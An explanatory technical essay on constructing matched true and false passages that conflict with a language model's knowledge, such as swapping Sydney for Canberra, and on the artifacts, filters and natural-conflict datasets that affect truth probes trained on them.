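Before changing anything, the experimenter checks that the model knows Australia's capital. One closed-book question is weak evidence, and a yes-or-no question is weaker still because models tend to agree with what the user suggests. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, therefore count a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer under several wordings and also rejects the alternative. Here the model would have to name Canberra every time and deny that Sydney is the capital. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not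 Enough*, used multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics, and required every model to answer correctly at least 80% of the time.

Keeping only facts the model knows removes swaps that contradict nothing it has learned, but it leaves every substitution artifact in place. It also widens one of these artifacts, the gap in surprisal between the original name and its substitute, because a model usually gives the right name a high probability when it knows the fact well.

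The next step is to draw the substitute from the same relation. In Wikidata, a relation such as "capital" links a subject (Australia) to an answer (Canberra). Xie and colleagues took their wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions about the same relation. This rules out Taiwan, which is a location but not a city. Obscure names can still appear, because regions have capitals too. Néma is the capital of a region of Mauritania, which is probably why it appears in their dataset as the capital of the Kingdom of France.

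Drawing false answers from a relation can add a new artifact. PopQA's questions about religions, colors and sports have few possible answers, so some answers could recur often in the false passages. The program can prevent this artifact by shuffling the answers among the passages and using each one exactly once. Sydney, for example, would appear in a true passage about New South Wales and in the false one about Australia. Every name then occurs equally often in true and false passages, so neither the names nor their rarity can separate the two groups. The program must also check that the new answer is false, since a film can have two producers.

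Shuffling doesn't ensure that each name fits its new passage, so the program can choose a shuffle that gives each passage a name about as probable there as the original. The probabilities should come from a model that hasn't learned the answer, because matching on the studied model's probabilities, as Servedio and colleagues did, can exclude the facts that model knows best. Sydney is a much better match than Néma, but a plausible substitute is often a common mistake, which the model may have seen many times in training. So the experimenter should repeat the rejection test with the final substitute.

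The true and false versions of a passage also need to match in length. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs. The false versions were about 28 characters longer on average, and only 1% of the pairs matched in length. The difference was almost the same whether the replacements were random or followed one fixed mapping from old names to new ones.

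### Replacing the details that depend on the name

Sydney is on the coast, so the third version in the table still contradicts itself. Replacing the location, the lake and the population removes the contradiction. The passage then makes one false claim, about the capital, and the rest is true of Sydney. However, the program has changed the text in several places instead of one, and each change can damage the grammar or introduce another error.

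This takes a lot of work in longer documents. Tighidet and colleagues had an AI system draft the annotations and replacement rules for their 100 documents, and 15 people then checked them. This took about 200 hours, and almost half of the question-answer pairs needed correction. The average number of rules per document ranged from about 8 to 57, depending on the theme. Some rules kept new numbers within a range around the old ones to prevent implausible values, such as a person living to 800.

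In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated the replacement. They collected 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and game rulebooks. A language model, GLM-5.2, rewrote each one with new proper nouns and numbers, renumbered its sections and reordered its lists. The researchers wanted training material that a model would have to read to answer questions about it, rather than relying on memory.

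To check this, they had a large model answer each question with and without the rewritten document, and a judge model graded the answers against a list of requirements. They kept a question only if the model met at least 60% of the requirements with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points. On the first attempt, 32.5% of the questions failed. In a separate check, a model that had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory scored nearly zero after the rewrite.

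That result suits their purpose, but it doesn't establish a knowledge conflict. A model can fail without the document either because the document contradicts what the model learned in training or because it describes something absent from the training data. Suppose the program also replaced "Australia", producing "Veltmar is the capital of Osterane". The passage could be coherent without contradicting anything the model learned.

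To keep the conflict, the program should replace the details that belong to the answer and keep the ones that identify the subject. The experimenter can then repeat the closed-book test with the names now in the passage. If the model says "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, the passage about Sydney still contradicts that answer, but if the model has no answer for Osterane, the conflict is gone. Some cases will fall in between, because a model may recognize a famous document under its new names.

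Extensive replacement may also leave its own trace. Wu and colleagues compared rewritten documents with 320 unaltered ones and found that the model's median reasoning length was about 4,000 tokens on the rewritten documents and 2,600 on the unaltered ones. The questions differed, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. Still, comparing rewritten false documents with unaltered true ones would be risky.

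### Treating both versions alike

The false passage about Sydney has now been edited several times, while the true one about Canberra hasn't been edited at all. To remove this difference, the experimenter can have a language model reword both, with the same instruction to keep the facts. The true version might become "Australia has its capital at Canberra, an inland city of fewer than a million people on Lake Burley Griffin". Both passages then reflect the model's writing habits, so a probe can't use those habits to tell them apart.

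The two versions still differ in content, and a rewriter with some knowledge of geography could correct the false one, or drop the word "capital" from it, while leaving the true one alone. The experimenter therefore has to check that each rewrite still makes its intended claim.

Sun and colleagues wanted both plausible and implausible contradictions of what a model believed. They took the plausible ones from existing datasets and had a language model create the implausible ones by rewriting passages that agreed with that model's beliefs. They compared the models' answers and didn't train probes. A probe trained to separate the implausible passages from the others could succeed by detecting the rewriter's style, because only the implausible passages were rewritten.

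The next step is to check the passages for grammar, support and coherence. To check that the altered text supports the new answer, *Where's Waldo?* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Terra to insert a conflicting fact into a document and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer the original question from the result. About 12,000 question-answer pairs passed this and the study's other checks. The question-answering test catches failed replacements, but grammar needs a separate check because a model can easily extract "Sydney" from an ungrammatical passage.

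A coherence check can remove the conflicts that models recognize most easily, since a checking model may reject the Sydney passage just because Sydney isn't the capital. It is safer to hide the claim about the capital and ask the model only whether the remaining details fit Sydney. The experimenter should also run the same checks on the true and false versions, and drop the pair if either fails. If only the false passages had to support their answers clearly, they would end up more explicit than the true ones, and a probe could use that difference to tell them apart.

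Finally, the experimenter trains a text-only classifier on some of the pairs and uses it to find problems in the rest. Suppose the program often replaces a small capital with the country's largest city, as it did here. False passages would then mention larger populations, and even a word-counting classifier could learn to associate "million" with false passages. Adding pairs that replace a large capital with a smaller city, such as Paris with Lyon, would help balance this.

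The experimenter can also discard pairs that the classifier ranks correctly, but should not discard all of them. If the classifier ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, removing all 70 leaves only the 30 it ranks backwards, and a probe could then score perfectly by using the same cue in reverse. Removing 40 of the 70 leaves 30 pairs ranked correctly and 30 ranked backwards, so this classifier does no better than guessing. Other classifiers may still detect the edits, so the experimenter should test the final set with one that played no part in the selection. This filtering also does not remove clashes that take factual knowledge to detect.

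### Passages written from scratch

An experimenter can ask a language model to write a passage instead of editing an existing one. This avoids leftover details but can leave traces in the style. Xie and colleagues' passage about Néma appeals to authority: "This can be seen in the official government website of France". Their passage about Paris cites no source and explains that the city became the capital because of its central location, strategic importance and long history as a royal center. A longer version of the Néma passage ends with an assurance that "there is no doubt" about the claim.

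The instructions may explain the difference. For the Paris passage, the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer the question and give the reason. For the Néma passage, they gave it the claim and asked for "a short piece of evidence", adding that it could "make up fake content". A request for evidence is more likely to produce cited sources than a request for a reason, which calls for an explanation. Other published passages from the evidence prompt cite a newspaper report, an interview and a medical journal, but these are illustrations, not a random sample, so they don't show how often the prompt produces such citations.

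A probe trained on such pairs could learn to treat appeals to sources as a sign of falsehood, and it would then do badly on a well-referenced encyclopedia article.

Xie and colleagues' data allow a partial test of this, because the choice of prompt depended on what the model remembered, not on what was true. On PopQA, ChatGPT's remembered answers were right for 44.6% of the questions and wrong for 44.4%. For example, it wrongly named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The request for a reason therefore produced the false passage, and the prompt that allowed invention produced the true one, about Otto Preminger. A probe that relies on traces of the prompt would label the false passage as true and the true one as false. But the request for a reason was always paired with the remembered answer, so this comparison can't show whether a probe detects the prompt or the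 model's belief.

Luo and colleagues use the same instructions for true and false answers. They give the generator a question and an answer to elaborate on, warning that the answer "may or may not reflect established consensus" without revealing whether it is right. The generator must not use words such as "counterintuitive" or "surprisingly", and it must include data and citations in either case. Another model then turns each text into a social media post, a short encyclopedic article and a formal paper, again with the same instructions for both versions. In the example here, the experimenter would use the same request for the Canberra and Sydney articles, changing only the city's name.

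Even without a label, a capable generator can often tell which answer is wrong, so the two versions can differ systematically in more than truth, contrary to what Luo and colleagues write. The generator can recall real studies to support the right answer, but it has to invent studies or misreport their findings to support the wrong one. A probe might detect the invented references instead of the false claim they support. Banning citations from both versions would remove this particular cue.

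### Conflicts that arise naturally

Some real documents contradict a model because the model is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, collected such cases from six question sets:

1. Ask the model each question without its passage.
2. Discard the questions it answers correctly, and those where the passage supports its answer anyway.
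3. Give the model the remaining questions with their passages, and record whether its answer changes.

For example, one model's answer was that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the passage correctly gives the disease as cholera. Nobody edited the passage, so it has no substitution artifacts. But this reverses the conflict in entity substitution, because the passage is true and the model's memory is false.

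This reversal matters because a truth probe can be meant to detect either what is actually true or what the model represents as true. The first kind should score the cholera passage as true, while the second might score it as false, at least if the passage doesn't change what the model represents as true. Ordinary swapped passages can't separate the two kinds because they contradict both the facts and what the model represents as true. Kortukov and colleagues' passages can, but they can't train a probe for actual truth by themselves, since all of them are meant to be true.

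An experimenter could train a conflict probe on unedited text by comparing passages that contradict the model's answers with passages that support them. However, the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder and involve rarer names. The model also assigns low probability to the correct answers to those questions, so surprisal would still differ between the two groups.

The conflicts may also be weaker than those in swapped passages. The models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, far below the highest rates that Longpre and colleagues found. Kortukov and colleagues take this as a sign that models readily update their answers from real documents. Another possible reason is that the models' wrong answers are often guesses. For example, one question asks who performed at "this year's halftime show", but the year is unclear without the passage, so the model's answer, Beyoncé,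 is unlikely to reflect a firm belief that the passage could contradict.

Real text that contradicts the model's answer can still mention that answer, as the same example shows. The passage names Coldplay as the main act but also mentions Beyoncé as a guest. Llama2-7B's wrong answer appeared in the passage in 5% to 28% of its conflict cases, depending on the question set. Such mentions affect the model's behavior. When Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B kept that answer in 12.5% of cases on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. A substitution program can control these mentions, but an experimenter who uses real documents has to accept them or discard the passage.

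*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) measures how far artificial conflicts differ from real text. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with web passages. The paper compares DRUID with ConflictQA and with CounterFact, a set of one-sentence statements such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". A passage counts as a conflict if it contradicts the verdict the model gave on the claim when shown no evidence.

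| Dataset | Average perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Average perplexity, Pythia 6.9B | Conflict rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 172.9 | 113.4 | 97% |
| ConflictQA | 7.6 | 9.3 | 71% |
| DRUID | 16.1 | 18.1 | 58% |

CounterFact's high perplexity reflects more than the effect of falsehood. Its texts average only 45 characters, which gives a model little context for predicting the next word. Half of them also state the correct fact. A few extreme values seem to raise the average perplexity too, since the standard deviation for Llama is 538.

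ConflictQA has the opposite problem. Its passages, many of them model-generated, are more predictable than real web text. If the true passages were human-written and the false ones generated, a probe could identify the false ones by their low surprisal. Matching true and false passages on who or what wrote them is therefore as important as matching the names.

The conflict rates support Hagström and colleagues' conclusion that artificial datasets exaggerate how often documents contradict a model, but the three figures aren't strictly comparable. The CounterFact and DRUID rates cover passages that support a claim, while the ConflictQA rate covers passages that refute one. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B on ConflictQA passages built around the memory of an older model, Llama 2 7B. The 71% may therefore partly reflect that a conflict built for one model doesn't always carry over to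 another.

Real passages are also harder to label. Half of DRUID's passages take no clear position on the claim or give too little information to settle it. The annotators judged whether each passage supports its claim, not whether the passage is true, so an experimenter would have to check the facts separately. Real text can also reveal the answer. Many of DRUID's passages come from fact-checking sites, and 9% of all its passages contain the word "False", compared with 0.1% of ConflictQA's.

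### Control, realism and the facts that remain

With matched pairs, the experimenter knows which claim changed and can measure most of the other differences. But the more closely the pairs match, the less they resemble the natural errors a probe would have to detect in use, which come with odd sources, missing context and unrelated mistakes. Those extra differences make it hard to say why a probe fails on natural errors. Matched pairs are therefore better for training a probe and finding out which cues it uses, while natural errors are better for testing whether it works elsewhere.

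Filtering shrinks the sample in either case. Luo and colleagues began with 150 questions. A language model classified 142 of them as having a plausible wrong answer, and 86 of those also met the accuracy requirement. With 86 independent pairs, a probe with no skill would have an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of samples, so small effects would be hard to detect.

The filters also leave different questions for different models. Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, Xie and colleagues kept about 67% for GPT-4, 56% for ChatGPT and 27% for Vicuna-33B. A probe may therefore work better on one model than on another because the questions differ. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every model to know every fact, but this favors facts that are easy for all the models.

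Filtering for natural conflicts selects in the opposite direction, because it keeps the questions a model gets wrong. In TriviaQA, 33% of questions produced a conflict for Llama2-7B, but only 15% did for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. As models improve, natural conflicts become rarer and probably involve more obscure facts.
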